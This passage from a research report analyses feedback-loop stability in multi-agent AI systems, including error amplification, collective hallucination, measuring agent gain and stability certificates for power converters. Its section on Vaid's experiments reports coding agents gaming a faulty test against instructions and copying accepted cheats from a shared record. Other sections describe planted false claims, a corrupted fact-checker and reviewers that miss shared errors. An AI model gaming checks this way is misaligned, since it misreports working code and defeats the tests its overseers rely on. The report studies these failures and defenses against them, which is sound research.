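where P records who reads whom, scaled so that each agent's inputs add up to 1. This is the series from the small-gain bound, except that the 0.9 is an assumption and not a measured reaction. They then ran 100 trials per layout, and in a further test changed the record's main number by 15 to see how far the final result moved.

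| Layout | Spectral radius of M | Total error over twelve steps | Shift in the final number after a planted change of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 1 | 2,094 | 238 |
| Mesh | 10 | 1,241 | 247 |
| Star | 10 | 1,184 | 444 |

The chain had the smallest spectral radius and the largest total error. It was also the least sensitive to the planted change, although the difference between it and the mesh could easily be due to chance.

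The two results fit together once one separates old errors from new ones. Let eₜ be the error after step t, k the share of an existing error that each step passes on, and ηₜ the new error that the step adds:

eₜ = k·eₜ₋₁ + ηₜ.

The spectral radius, which depends on k but not on η, describes how a single disturbance changes over time. The table gives the error after twelve steps.

| k | One error of 1 at the start | A new error of 1 at every step, in random directions (typical size) | A new error of 1 at every step, always in the same direction |
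|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0002 | 1.2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.28 | 2.2 | 7.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 3.5 | 12 |
| 1.2 | 8.9 | 13 | 40 |

At k = 1, existing errors aren't amplified, but new ones still accumulate. The last column applies especially to agents built on the same model, because a shared bias pushes every step in the same direction.

Averaging over several agents makes each new error smaller. If four agents err independently, the error in their average is half as large as one agent's. Parks and Alharthi's chain accumulated 1.77 times as much error as the star and 1.69 times as much as the mesh, fairly close to the predicted factor of 2. But the star and the mesh pass a single record through twelve steps, as the chain does, and use five and eight model calls per step where the chain uses one. The experiment therefore mainly shows the benefit of making more model calls at each step.

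That benefit shrinks when agents make the same mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of r, four agents reduce the error by a factor of √(4/(1 + 3r)). If correlation explains the whole shortfall, the observed ratios imply an r of about 0.09 for the star and 0.13 for the mesh. A correlation of 0.48, as between the trading models that Ross and colleagues compared, would lower the factor to 1.28.

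Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, puts both effects into one equation. If H lists the share of false claims in each agent's output, then

H(t+1) = W·H(t) + ε,

where W describes how strongly false claims pass between agents and ε stands for newly invented ones. Jamshidi concludes that false claims die out if the spectral radius of W is below 1. That is true only if agents stop inventing new ones. Otherwise, H settles at (I − W)⁻¹ε, which is above zero. Xie and colleagues' condition tells a designer whether one planted claim will spread, while Jamshidi's equation also gives the level of error to expect when nobody has planted anything.

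Jamshidi tested teams of six agents on 1,317 factual questions over five rounds, using agents built on GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max. When the teams were under attack and had no defenses, the share of false claims in the last round was 1.34 times that in the first. The factor was 1.18 when agents formed a ring, 1.37 when every agent read all the others, and 1.45 when a few well-connected agents passed on most messages.

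A factor above 1 can come from a stable or an unstable loop. A rise of 34 percent over five rounds requires a gain of about 1.08 per round if no new errors enter, and the errors would keep growing. If the agents instead add the same amount of new error each round, a gain of only about 0.25 produces the same rise, and the errors have almost stopped growing by the fifth round. Market researchers face the same ambiguity when they try to separate reactions from news. The paper's figures also need some caution, because Jamshidi gives a factor of 1.45 for the attack that corrupted the fact-checker, but the round-by-round rates rise from 8.9 to 16.4 percent, a factor of 1.84.

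### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can copy methods as well as claims. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, mostly running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem with a set of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions prohibited agents from tailoring their code to the tests and required them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by returning the wrong answer for that test's input.

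When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16 that shared a record of everyone's earlier code, in which an automatic check labeled code "accepted" if it passed the tests. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33 percent cheated. Vaid traced most of the increase to one sentence telling agents that code passing the tests would be accepted. When given that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams that were not given it.

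Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. In a team of 16, one accepted cheat would lead about 14 of the other 15 agents to cheat in the next round.

The effect varied between models. One accepted cheat in the record raised the cheating rate from 9 to 86 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. This result may not hold for other Claude models or tasks, since Vaid cites a study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

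Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop later agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the cheats stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated. Agents seem to have used the record partly as permission to cheat and partly as a source of working code. A "rejected" label removes the permission but leaves the code available to copy.

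The next table converts these rates into a gain for a team of seven, in which six agents read each cheat. The gain is the number of those six who would then cheat, and the small-gain condition requires it to be below 1. The rates come from different experiments, so the comparison is rough.

| What agents saw | Share who cheated | Cheaters among six readers |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted cheat | 94 percent | 5.6 |
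| Accepted cheat and a teammate's warning | 82 percent | 4.9 |
| Cheat without a label | 76 percent | 4.6 |
| Cheat after an AI review, nearly always rejected | 34 percent | 2.1 |
| Cheat without a label and one warning | 15 percent | 0.9 |
| Cheat without a label and two warnings | 2.5 percent | 0.15 |

Warnings from honest teammates worked much better when they came before the system accepted a cheat. When a reviewer rejects a cheat, it would lead to fewer than one more on average only if no more than two agents read it.

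Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the unlabeled code of six neighbors. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents submitted honest code. Agents with at least one cheating neighbor cheated 44 percent of the time, and the others 2 percent. On one problem, the share of cheaters among the remaining 191 agents rose from 11 percent in the first round to 30 percent three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12 percent.

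The first round suggests that this is not the runaway growth it resembles. Eleven percent of the 191 agents, or 21, cheated in that round, and at most six of them could see the planted cheater, so most copied nobody. (The 2 percent figure is lower, probably because it includes networks that worked on another problem.) Seeing honest code fail may have prompted these early cheaters. In a separate experiment, 14 percent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, and none cheated when the record was empty. If all later cheating came from copying, the gain was about 1.4 per round. If 11 percent of agents also started cheating on their own each round, a gain of 0.75 fits equally well, and cheating would level off at about 44 percent.

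It is also unclear whether cheating becomes a habit. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for agents that had not. But when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39 percent of the time if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32 percent if it had not. In the networks that worked on the other problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, despite the planted cheater. The tendency seems to last as long as the conversation and to depend heavily on the task. It could last longer if accepted cheats entered a shared memory or the training data of later models, but Vaid did not test this.

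### Loops that never end and loops that grow

If two agents each answer every message from the other, each message triggers one more, so the gain is 1. The exchange never ends, but it doesn't speed up. If three agents all answer every message from the others, each message triggers two more, so the number of messages doubles every round and passes 1,000 in the tenth.

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced a loop of the first kind by asking two agents in a test environment to answer each other's messages with a comment and a further question. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the word fragments by which providers bill. The average was under 7,000 a day, which costs little. The paper has no daily figures, so it is unclear whether the traffic rose, fell or stayed level. The agents also designed a protocol for working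 together, and one set up a permanent scheduled task to check for new messages. In two other attempts to start a loop, the agents stopped within minutes.

The test followed a false alarm in which an owner shut down an agent to end what looked like an infinite exchange. A person had been prompting the agents every few messages, but anyone who looked only at the number of messages would have thought the agents were keeping the exchange going themselves.

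The computation needed per round can grow even when the number of messages per round does not, because many agents reread the whole conversation before each reply. If every message is 200 tokens long, 1,000 messages contain 200,000 tokens, but the agents process about 100 million tokens while writing them. Doubling the length of the conversation roughly quadruples the number of tokens processed.

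Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops that could keep calling a model or tool without an effective limit. They confirmed 68 such loops in 47 projects, 0.7 percent of the total. In 17 cases, the program retried a failed step indefinitely. In 16, it kept running tools as long as the model issued tool calls, and in 14, several agents could exchange messages with no limit on turns. The true number is higher, because a comparison with other methods revealed seven loops the scan had missed.

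Of the 68 loops, 19 also add to the agent's history on each pass, so the model has more text to process each time. In one customer-service assistant, the program adds a reminder to the conversation and tries again whenever the model returns an empty answer. The other 49 could run forever with a roughly steady amount of processing per pass. Hou and colleagues analyzed the code without running it, so they did not observe any of these loops running indefinitely. A limit on turns would stop all of them, but it would not lower the gain, just as a ceiling on the booksellers' prices would not.

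### When do reviewers and checks stop the spread?

Many designers connect agents so that the agents will catch one another's mistakes, and some results support this. In Jamshidi's tests, 13.1 percent of a single agent's claims were false, compared with 11.8 percent for a team without defenses, although the team used six times as many tokens. Parks and Alharthi's star network accumulated 43 percent less error than their chain. Both gains are consistent with averaging out independent mistakes, but they don't show that a team removes a false claim once several agents have adopted it.

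Xie and colleagues' condition shows how good a check would have to be. If a check removes a share q of the false claims that pass along each link, the adoption rate falls to (1 − q)b, and the claim stops growing when

q > 1 − d/(bρ).

In the two frameworks with the higher estimates of correction, q must exceed 87 percent and 89 percent, respectively. If d were 0.02 in the second framework, the check would have to catch 97 percent. If agents never drop a claim, no imperfect check is enough. Helping agents discard claims they have already adopted can therefore matter as much as screening new ones.

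Xie and colleagues built a claim-tracking layer that splits each message into single claims and compares them with a record of confirmed ones. It blocks any claim that contradicts the record and returns it to the sender for correction. It either sends unfamiliar claims through an outside check or passes them on tagged as unverified. The table compares this layer with other defenses against deliberately planted errors.

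| Defense | Runs that ended without the error | Runs that also produced a usable result | Tokens per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32 percent | 32 percent | 12,700 |
| Screening whole messages | 79 percent | 11 percent | 19,900 |
| Restricting which agent may act next | 76 percent | 16 percent | 13,300 |
| Claim tracking, fastest version | 89 percent | 88 percent | 21,200 |
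| Claim tracking, strictest version | 94 percent | 93 percent | 57,600 |

The second and third defenses stopped the error mostly by halting the work. The claim-tracking figures are averages; in the worst setting, the fastest version kept only 58 percent of runs free of the error.

The defense worked mostly by blocking flagged claims. When Xie and colleagues left the checks on but let flagged claims through, only 3 percent of runs ended without the error, about the same as with no defense. Vaid's reviewer failed in a similar way because it rejected the cheats but left them where other agents could read them. A reviewer lowers the gain mainly by controlling what the other agents read. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread.

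Claim tracking may still have left the gain above 1. In a team with a coordinator, the fastest version cut b from 0.42 to 0.07, but bρ still exceeded d by 0.12. At that rate, a claim would double its reach about every six rounds, so little of the growth would appear in the short trials. This estimate is uncertain because the fitted d fell to zero with claim tracking on, although tracking should make correction more likely. When few agents adopt a claim, there is little data on how often they drop it.

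Jamshidi's results also suggest that a single safeguard is often too weak. Checking claims against outside sources lowered the amplification factor from 1.34 to 1.18. Also lowering trust in unreliable agents and temporarily excluding the worst ones brought it to 1.08. The factor fell below 1 only in some settings, such as the ring, or when the exclusion rule was strict enough to remove about two of the six agents.

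A reviewer's average catch rate can also hide false claims that it misses every time. Suppose a reviewer catches 94 percent of false claims. If it has a 94 percent chance of catching any given claim each time it appears, few claims will get past it twice. But if it always misses the same 6 percent because it shares the agents' mistaken beliefs, those claims spread as if there were no reviewer. This is more likely when the reviewer is built on the same model as the agents.

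A tool check, such as a program test or a database lookup, doesn't depend on what the agents believe, but it can still be wrong. A faulty test in Vaid's experiments failed every honest solution and marked the cheating ones as accepted. In Jamshidi's tests, corrupting the fact-checker led to an amplification factor of 1.45, compared with 1.28 for corrupting one agent and 1.12 for two.

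## Can an AI agent's gain be measured?

An AI agent's gain can be measured only in part. When the agent's output is a number, such as a price or an order, testers can measure its gain in the situations they try, but this doesn't establish its largest possible gain. The mathematical methods that could do so work only for neural networks far smaller than today's language models. Gain is harder to measure when the output is text, because text has no agreed unit of size. Testers can instead measure the loop gain of the whole system while it runs, which can reveal a slow drift toward instability but may not warn of a sudden jump.

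### What to measure

A trading agent's gain is the number of units it trades per dollar of mispricing, which was 1.15 to 1.51 for the agents that Ross and colleagues tested. Market impact is in dollars per unit traded, so multiplying the two cancels the units of measurement and gives the loop gain as a plain number. This also works for agents that set prices or spend money, as long as both ends of each link use the same unit.

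Shopping agents choose between options, so their gain is a change in the probability of a choice. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) had 28 language models choose hotels in 3,600 tasks and estimated how strongly price affected each model's choices. Suppose a model picks each of two equally attractive hotels half the time, and one of them raises its price by 10 percent. By these estimates, GPT-5.4 would then pick that hotel about 34 percent of the time and Qwen3 30B-A3B about 49 percent. Five other models barely reacted to price but reacted very strongly to the order of the list, picking the first hotel 88 to 100 percent of the time. An agent's gain therefore has to be measured separately for each input.

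The usual approach for text is to convert each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its content, and compute the similarity of two embeddings, which is at most 1. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) shows how this can mislead. It compares a sentence saying that funding for research grants "may" be available with one saying that it "may very well" be. Their similarity is 0.96, but negating one of them raises it to 0.98. If distance is 1 minus similarity, the sentences with opposite meanings are half as far apart as those that differ only in emphasis. An agent that reversed its advice because of two added words could then have a measured gain of 0.02/0.04 = 0.5, well within the small-gain limit.

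*Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) notes that the standard definition of similarity rests mainly on topic and leaves out negation. According to *Semantic Distance Measurement based on Multi-Kernel Gaussian Processes* (2025), embeddings also often do poorly with ordered scales, such as degrees of positive or negative feeling. This is a serious gap here because a chain of agents that turns "slightly worried" into "worried" and then "alarmed" is amplifying a signal. *Distance-to-Distance Ratio* (2026) proposes a measure that detects small edits better, but it can compare only texts of equal length, and agents' replies rarely are.

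Counting the agents that rely on a claim, as Xie and colleagues did, gives a gain with a clear meaning, but only for the claims that testers thought to track. If an agent distorts a claim before passing it on, someone has to decide whether it is still the same claim. Testers can instead measure the final action, such as a payment or a trade. This measure has natural units and is closest to the actual harm, but a false belief can circulate for many rounds before any agent acts on it, and until then the measured gain is zero.

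### Testing by perturbation

Language models answer partly at random, so two identical inputs can lead to different actions. A workable definition of gain for such an agent is the change in its average action divided by the change in the input. To measure it, a tester can:

1. record real situations, including everything the agent saw;
2. replay each one several times unchanged, to find out how much the agent's actions vary by chance;
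3. change one input by a known amount, such as lowering the latest price by $1, and replay the situation again;
4. divide the change in the average action by the change in the input;
5. report the average ratio and the largest one, separately for each input.

For example, suppose that lowering the price by $1 in five recorded situations changes an agent's order by 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 6.2 units. The average gain is 2 and the highest is 6.2. If each unit traded moves the price by 30 cents, the loop gain is 0.6 on average but 1.86 in the fifth situation. A price move would grow for as long as conditions resembled the fifth situation, even though the average suggests a stable market.

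*Sensitivity Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) defines two similar measures for language models. Both use the difference between the probabilities of all possible answers before and after a change in the input. One averages this difference over a chosen set of changes, and the other takes its maximum over all permitted changes.

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) applied perturbation testing to three language models, with 108 market snapshots and three repeats of each. The snapshots varied the latest price change, the news and whether the agent's 300 shares had already lost money. All three models sold the entire position in response to an alarming headline, but they responded differently to falling prices. A model that sells when prices fall can amplify a crash, whereas one that reacts only to news can start a crash but not amplify it. Each combination of conditions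 produced only nine answers, so even if none was "sell", the true rate of selling could be as high as 28 percent (at 95 percent confidence).

In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026), by contrast, a bad headline did not make the agents sell. The headlines may explain the difference. This benchmark replayed published news about 56 of the largest American companies, while the first test included hoaxes, such as a fake tweet about the drugmaker Eli Lilly. We therefore learn little from a measured reaction to "bad news" unless we know what the news was.

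Results also depend on which input testers change. *AgentPerturb* (2026) corrupted information in three ways at four points in agents' work, and found that the location of the corruption affected performance more than its type. The agents often passed on the corrupted information without detecting it.

Testing one agent alone can also give a poor idea of how a group will behave. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had agents play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. They described the same personality to the agents in two different wordings. Against four fixed programs, the rewording changed GPT-5.2's rate of cooperation by 27 percentage points on average. When two GPT-5.2 agents played each other, it changed the rate by 75 points, from 98 to 23 percent.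 With DeepSeek-V3.2, the effect was smaller against a copy of itself than against the fixed programs.

If the interaction multiplied the effect by 1/(1 − k), GPT-5.2's figures would imply a loop gain, k, of about 0.64. The estimate is rough, partly because cooperation cannot go above 100 percent or below zero. The rewording only starts the loop, and its effect on one agent doesn't show how far it will spread. To predict that, a tester would have to vary the opponent's moves, because the loop feeds those moves back to the agent.

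### Why samples cannot establish the worst case

The largest ratio in a test is only a lower limit on the agent's true gain. If an agent shows no dangerous reaction in 300 randomly chosen situations, a tester can be 95 percent confident that it would react dangerously in fewer than 1 percent of such situations. An agent that makes 10,000 decisions a day could still react dangerously up to 100 times a day. Runaway loops also take agents into situations that no one has recorded. A test of the booksellers' software on ordinary prices would not have included a book priced at $23 million.

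Making the input changes very small doesn't help. *ReplayLens* (2026) explains why for an agent that scores every possible action and picks the one with the highest score. If a change in the input moves each score by at most 1 point, the gap between the best action and the runner-up can shrink by at most 2 points, so the agent will choose the same action wherever the gap was larger than 2 points. With small enough changes, a finite test can find no reaction even though the agent reacts sharply somewhere between the tested points.

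The rule "sell all 300 shares if the price is down 5 percent" is an extreme case. The agent sells nothing at 4.99 percent and everything at 5 percent. Suppose a tester picks starting falls at random between 0 and 10 percent and then makes each one slightly larger:

| Size of the change (percentage points) | Share of tests that trigger a sale | Worst ratio (shares per point) | Average ratio (shares per point) |
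|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 percent | 300 | 30 |
| 0.1 | 1 percent | 3,000 | 30 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 percent | 30,000 | 30 |

The worst ratio grows without limit as the change shrinks, so the rule has no finite incremental gain. The average stays at 30. The average better describes a large crowd of agents with thresholds spread evenly over that range, while the worst ratio better describes a crowd that shares one threshold.

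Allowing a constant offset b, as in the original small-gain theorem, still gives a useful guarantee. Suppose that selling 100 shares lowers the price by 1 percentage point. The agent never sells more than 300 shares, so it has a gain of 0 with an offset of 300. Its selling can therefore deepen any fall by at most 3 points. The agent also never sells more than 60 shares per point of decline, so it has a gain of 60 with no offset. The loop gain is then 60 × 0.01 = 0.6, and an outside fall of d can grow to at most d/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5d. An outside fall of less than 2 points therefore never reaches the threshold.

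Both guarantees weaken quickly as identical agents are added. With ten agents, the first guarantee allows 30 extra points of decline, and the second no longer holds because the loop gain is 6.

### What control theory offers so far

Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, analyze a single AI agent that controls a physical system and can change its own settings, strategy, tools and goals while running. Their March paper treats stability as a budget. In the version they simulate, the system is stable if

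γ − Lρ − βτ − (ln ν)/T > 0.

Here γ is how fast the system would recover if the agent's settings stayed fixed. The other terms are costs:

- Lρ is the cost of learning, where ρ is how fast the agent changes its settings and L is how sensitive the system is to those changes;
- βτ is the cost of delay, which grows with the total delay τ;
- (ln ν)/T is the cost of switching strategies, where T is the average time between switches and ν is the largest factor by which one switch can raise an energy-like measure of the system's deviation.

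The full condition also includes terms for changing goals and reorganizing the agent's workflow. All of these count toward the same limit, so an agent that learns faster must switch strategies less often. In the simulated example, γ is 0.609 and ν is 2.2. Without learning or delay, the agent must wait at least 1.3 seconds on average between switches. With the modest learning and delay in the paper's stable case, the minimum rises to 1.9 seconds.

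Eslami and Yu call the sign of this margin a reliable early indicator of instability, because in their unstable example it is negative before any growth is visible. But they calculated the margin from settings they already knew, and the costs in that example were almost nine times the budget. A positive margin is also sufficient but not necessary for stability, so a system with a negative margin may still be stable.

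They acknowledge that the required constants may be hard to establish for language models. Their theory also covers only one agent and leaves out misunderstandings of language. With several agents, the terms of the budget may belong to different owners, none of whom could check the condition alone.

*Large Language Models in the Loop*, a September 2026 survey by Du and Chan, recommends using the language model as a slow supervisor that chooses settings for a fast conventional controller, which engineers can prove is stable. The model's mistakes then act as outside disturbances. If the controller's output changes by at most Lκ for each unit of error in its settings, an error of size δ changes the output by at most Lκ·δ. A system that tolerates bounded disturbances will therefore stay near its target.

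Du and Chan present this as "a design template, not a theorem", because no general bound on δ exists. Language models can be confident when they are wrong, so their own probabilities don't reveal how large their errors are. The survey finds almost no stability proofs for systems with a language model in the loop. For groups of agents that communicate in words, it asks what the "quantization error of a sentence" would be, meaning how much information an agent loses by putting a precise state into words.

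### Bounding the gain of a neural network

Since testing can't find the worst case, researchers have tried to calculate it from a network's weights. The incremental gain of a neural network is called its Lipschitz constant. Calculating it exactly is computationally hard, so most methods compute an upper bound. The simplest method bounds each layer separately and multiplies the results. If each of 100 layers can at most double a change, the bound for the whole network is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, even if no change to a real input is doubled at every layer.

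Wang, Seiler and colleagues developed a faster method for analyzing simple layered networks inside a control loop (*Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, 2026). The gain of a language model is much harder to bound, because the standard attention mechanism, which relates each word to the others, has no finite gain over all possible inputs. To enforce a bound, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues modified the transformer design and limited the weights throughout training (*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, 2025).

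| System | Largest size handled | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simple network in a loop, most precise method | 60 layers of 50 neurons | ran out of memory at 80 layers on a laptop |
| Simple network in a loop, new method | 5,000 layers of 50 neurons | finite bound on the gain of the whole loop |
| Language model with a gain bound below 10 | 145 million parameters | predicted 21 percent of next tokens correctly |
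| Language model as accurate as the ordinary version | 145 million parameters | predicted 39 percent correctly, but the bound rose to 10²⁶⁴ |

Wang and colleagues also show how much precision the small-gain theorem loses by reducing a network to a single number. In a simulated spacecraft docking, the most precise method bounded the loop's gain at 1.15, the new method at 1.23, and the best small-gain calculation at 1.79.

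The bound of 10²⁶⁴ is too loose to be useful, and it doesn't mean that the language model is that sensitive. On a large sample of text, the model's internal values never exceeded 160, compared with a maximum of 148,480 in the ordinary version.

Even a tight bound would not show how much an agent's actions can change. It limits how much the scores of possible next words can change, but an agent that always picks the highest-scoring word can still switch from "hold" to "sell" after a tiny change in the scores. The bound also measures changes in the numbers that represent the input, which may not match changes in meaning.

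*Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness* (2025) concludes from theory that longer reasoning reduces the effect of changes in the input, but it assumes that each reasoning step has a gain below 1.

### What changes the gain after testing

A measured gain applies to one version of the model, with one set of instructions and tools, under the conditions of the test. Switching to a cheaper model from the same family can change the gain substantially. Kireyev estimates that GPT-5.4 would pay $107 more for a $250 hotel room if its review score were one point higher, while GPT-5.4 Mini would pay $222 more and GPT-5.4 Nano $500 more.

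Instructions can matter just as much. In Hansen and Lee's experiment, one added line made the models start copying the crowd. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which harmless-looking prompt differences substantially changed the prices competing agents charged.

*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that, across 50 open models, larger models and those further trained on example answers were less sensitive to irrelevant changes in wording. This makes test results more repeatable, but it doesn't imply a lower gain, because a model can give the same answer to a rephrased question and still react strongly to a falling price.

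Memory affects the gain because it determines which past events the agent can react to. In del Rio-Chanona and colleagues' forecasting markets, GPT-4 settled when it could reread three rounds of its own reasoning but not when it could reread only one.

A new tool can have a large effect because agents have feedback loops of their own, such as retrying a failed step. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) models an agent's work as a chain of steps with fixed probabilities of moving from one to the next, and estimates how changing one step affects the final success rate. For example, if each attempt at a task succeeds 8 percent of the time, fails permanently 2 percent of the time and otherwise leads to another attempt, the agent eventually succeeds in 80 percent of cases. If a new tool raises the permanent failure rate to 3 percent and reduces retries by the same amount, overall success drops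 to 73 percent. *TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) found that small disturbances in a single component of a trading agent could spread through its decisions and lead to runaway exposure.

Lee's results for earnings days suggest that market stress can raise the loop gain even if the agent doesn't change. Testers therefore need to include stressed conditions, but they have the fewest records of those conditions.

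### Measuring the whole loop while it runs

Instead of measuring each agent, one can watch how the system recovers from everyday disturbances. Suppose that each round a fraction k of the last deviation remains and a new random shock arrives:

xₜ₊₁ = k·xₜ + shock.

If the shocks are independent with variance σ², the variance V of the deviations settles where V = k²V + σ², so

V = σ²/(1 − k²).

The correlation between one round's deviation and the next is k itself. As k approaches 1, deviations become larger and last longer:

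| Loop gain k | Variance relative to the shocks | Rounds for half of a deviation to fade |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 7 |
| 0.95 | 10 | 14 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 69 |

Slower recovery can therefore be a sign that a loop is approaching instability. Measuring recovery doesn't require the agents' code or a unit for their internal messages, and it automatically includes the effects of updates and market stress.

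If agents overcorrect, k is negative and the deviations switch sign every round. The variance formula is the same, but the warning sign is a correlation close to −1, which someone looking only for slow recovery would miss.

The estimates need a lot of data. With 100 rounds and a true k of 0.9, the estimated k typically varies by about 0.04 and is too low by about 0.04 on average, so the loop looks safer than it is. The observer must also record every round, because with one observation every ten rounds, the correlation between consecutive observations is only 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35.

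### False alarms and missed ones

Larger shocks can look like stronger feedback. Doubling the size of the shocks quadruples the variance, so a loop with k = 0.5 and doubled shocks fluctuates about as much as a loop with k = 0.9 and the original shocks. The correlation between rounds can distinguish them, but only if the shocks are independent. If bad news keeps arriving for several rounds, deviations persist even without feedback. Estimates of branching ratios have the same problem.

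A small deliberate disturbance gives a clearer answer, because the tester knows when it began and how large it was. A seller could change its price by 1 percent at random times and record how much of the change comes back through its rivals' responses. Engineers test power converters in a similar way when they can't see inside them. In a live market, however, the test affects other people, and a disturbance small enough to be harmless may be hard to distinguish from ordinary price changes.

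Even a fairly accurate monitor could raise mostly false alarms. A monitor that checks a stock market every minute makes about 98,000 checks a year. If 1 percent of the checks on a healthy market trigger an alarm, the monitor will raise almost 1,000 false alarms a year, and perhaps detect a single real crisis. Requiring several alarms in a row would reduce the false alarms but also delay the response.

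The alarm may also come too late or not at all. In the 2010 flash crash, the supply of buyers collapsed within minutes, and the most dangerous trading lasted 14 seconds. Agents with a shared threshold are even harder to catch. If they all sell when prices fall 5 percent, they do nothing during smaller falls, so the measured loop gain is zero until they all sell. Anyone monitoring such agents would need to know how many thresholds lie just below the current price.

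### Who would hold the data

A firm can measure some loops from its own records. Bordeebook's owner could have seen its price climbing at a steady rate without knowing anything about profnath's software. But a firm can't see loops that bypass its own agents, and it may not be able to tell which other firm is responsible for a reaction.

An exchange is in a better position because it sees every order and which account placed it. Online marketplaces have similar records of their sellers' prices. But exchanges and marketplaces may not know which accounts belong to AI agents or which models those agents use. A model provider knows more about the model but sees only its own customers' requests, and it often doesn't see the trades or purchases that follow. Firms may also be unwilling to share data that reveal their strategies, so Kohli proposes a privacy-preserving measure of the agents' combined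 trading.

Gain is hardest to measure when agents from different firms message each other directly. Each firm has only its own agent's logs, and no exchange or marketplace records the rest.

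## Where are stability conditions already required of separate machines?

European railways and a few electricity grids already set stability conditions that each new machine must meet on its own. Adaptive cruise control has an equally clear stability condition, but researchers have found that cars on sale fail it. Internet senders mostly follow one by convention, because nobody can force them to. In each case, competing firms build machines that operate in the same system without seeing one another's designs.

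### Why stable converters can oscillate together

A power converter is an electronic device that connects a solar farm, battery, train or data center to the grid. Its software measures the grid's voltage and adjusts the current many times a second. Each adjustment slightly changes the voltage that nearby converters measure, so the converters form feedback loops through the wires.

Some converters make a voltage drop worse. When the voltage drops 1 percent, a train that keeps its power constant draws 1 percent more current, which lowers the voltage further. Engineers call this negative resistance because an ordinary resistor would draw less current. Suppose the wires remove 1 unit of energy from an oscillation in each cycle and each converter adds 0.3. The oscillation dies out with three converters but grows with four, even though each converter would be stable alone.

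On 21 November 2021, the grid on the Hawaiian island of Kauai oscillated at 18 to 20 hertz (cycles per second). Groß shows in *Dynamic droop specifications for GFM IBRs* that a generic converter model that replicates the event has positive feedback at those frequencies. Huang, Häberle and colleagues (2026) report in *Decentralized Stability Certificates for Interoperability in Power-Electronics-Dominated Power Systems* that grid operators put great effort into reconstructing such events but still largely cannot predict them. A full model of the grid would be too large to analyze, and manufacturers keep their designs secret. Researchers therefore want a stability certificate, which is a test applied to each device alone. If every device passes, the connected system is guaranteed to be stable.

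### Passivity over a range of frequencies

Passivity, the rule that a device may not give out more energy than it has received and stored, suits converters because the energy involved is physical. To test a converter, an engineer adds a small ripple to the voltage at one frequency and measures the ripple in the current. The converter passes at that frequency if the two ripples are at most a quarter of a cycle apart, which means it has no negative resistance there. The engineer repeats the test at other frequencies.

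Huang and colleagues name three documents that impose a stability condition on grid-forming converters, which set their own voltage instead of following the grid's. The documents come from the North American reliability organization NERC, the research consortium UNIFI and the Finnish grid operator Fingrid.

| Issuer | What the converter must do | Kind of document |
|---|---|---|
| NERC | behave passively from 0 to 300 hertz | white paper |
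| UNIFI | be passive from about 4 to 40 hertz and have a low gain from 10 to 40 hertz | consortium specification |
| Fingrid | show positive resistance from 0 to 47 and from 53 to 250 hertz | study requirements for grid batteries and other storage |

Fingrid's range has a gap around 50 hertz, the grid's own frequency, where a typical grid-forming converter is not passive. In work for UNIFI, Groß presents passivity and low gain as alternatives, each suited to a different kind of converter, whereas Huang and colleagues require both.

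Huang and colleagues describe all three documents as grid codes, the technical rules that a plant must meet to connect, but the documents are not equally binding. NERC's *Grid Forming Functional Specifications for BPS-Connected Battery Energy Storage Systems* (2023) is a white paper. The UNIFI Consortium's *UNIFI Specifications for Grid-Forming Inverter-Based Resources* (2026) is meant to let equipment from any vendor work together, but a consortium cannot refuse anyone a grid connection. *Testing the Performance of Grid-Forming Resources* (2025), by ESIG, an association of grid engineers, describes the leading specifications as preliminary and not mandatory.

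Fingrid has the most power to enforce its condition. According to Fingrid's *Grid code specifications* (2025), the Finnish regulator confirmed the company's current codes in March 2025, and they took effect immediately for new power plants and storage of at least 0.8 kilowatts. Fingrid also requires plant owners to study whether their converters could cause instability. However, the frequency ranges in the table come from a separate 2023 document, so it is less certain how binding they are.

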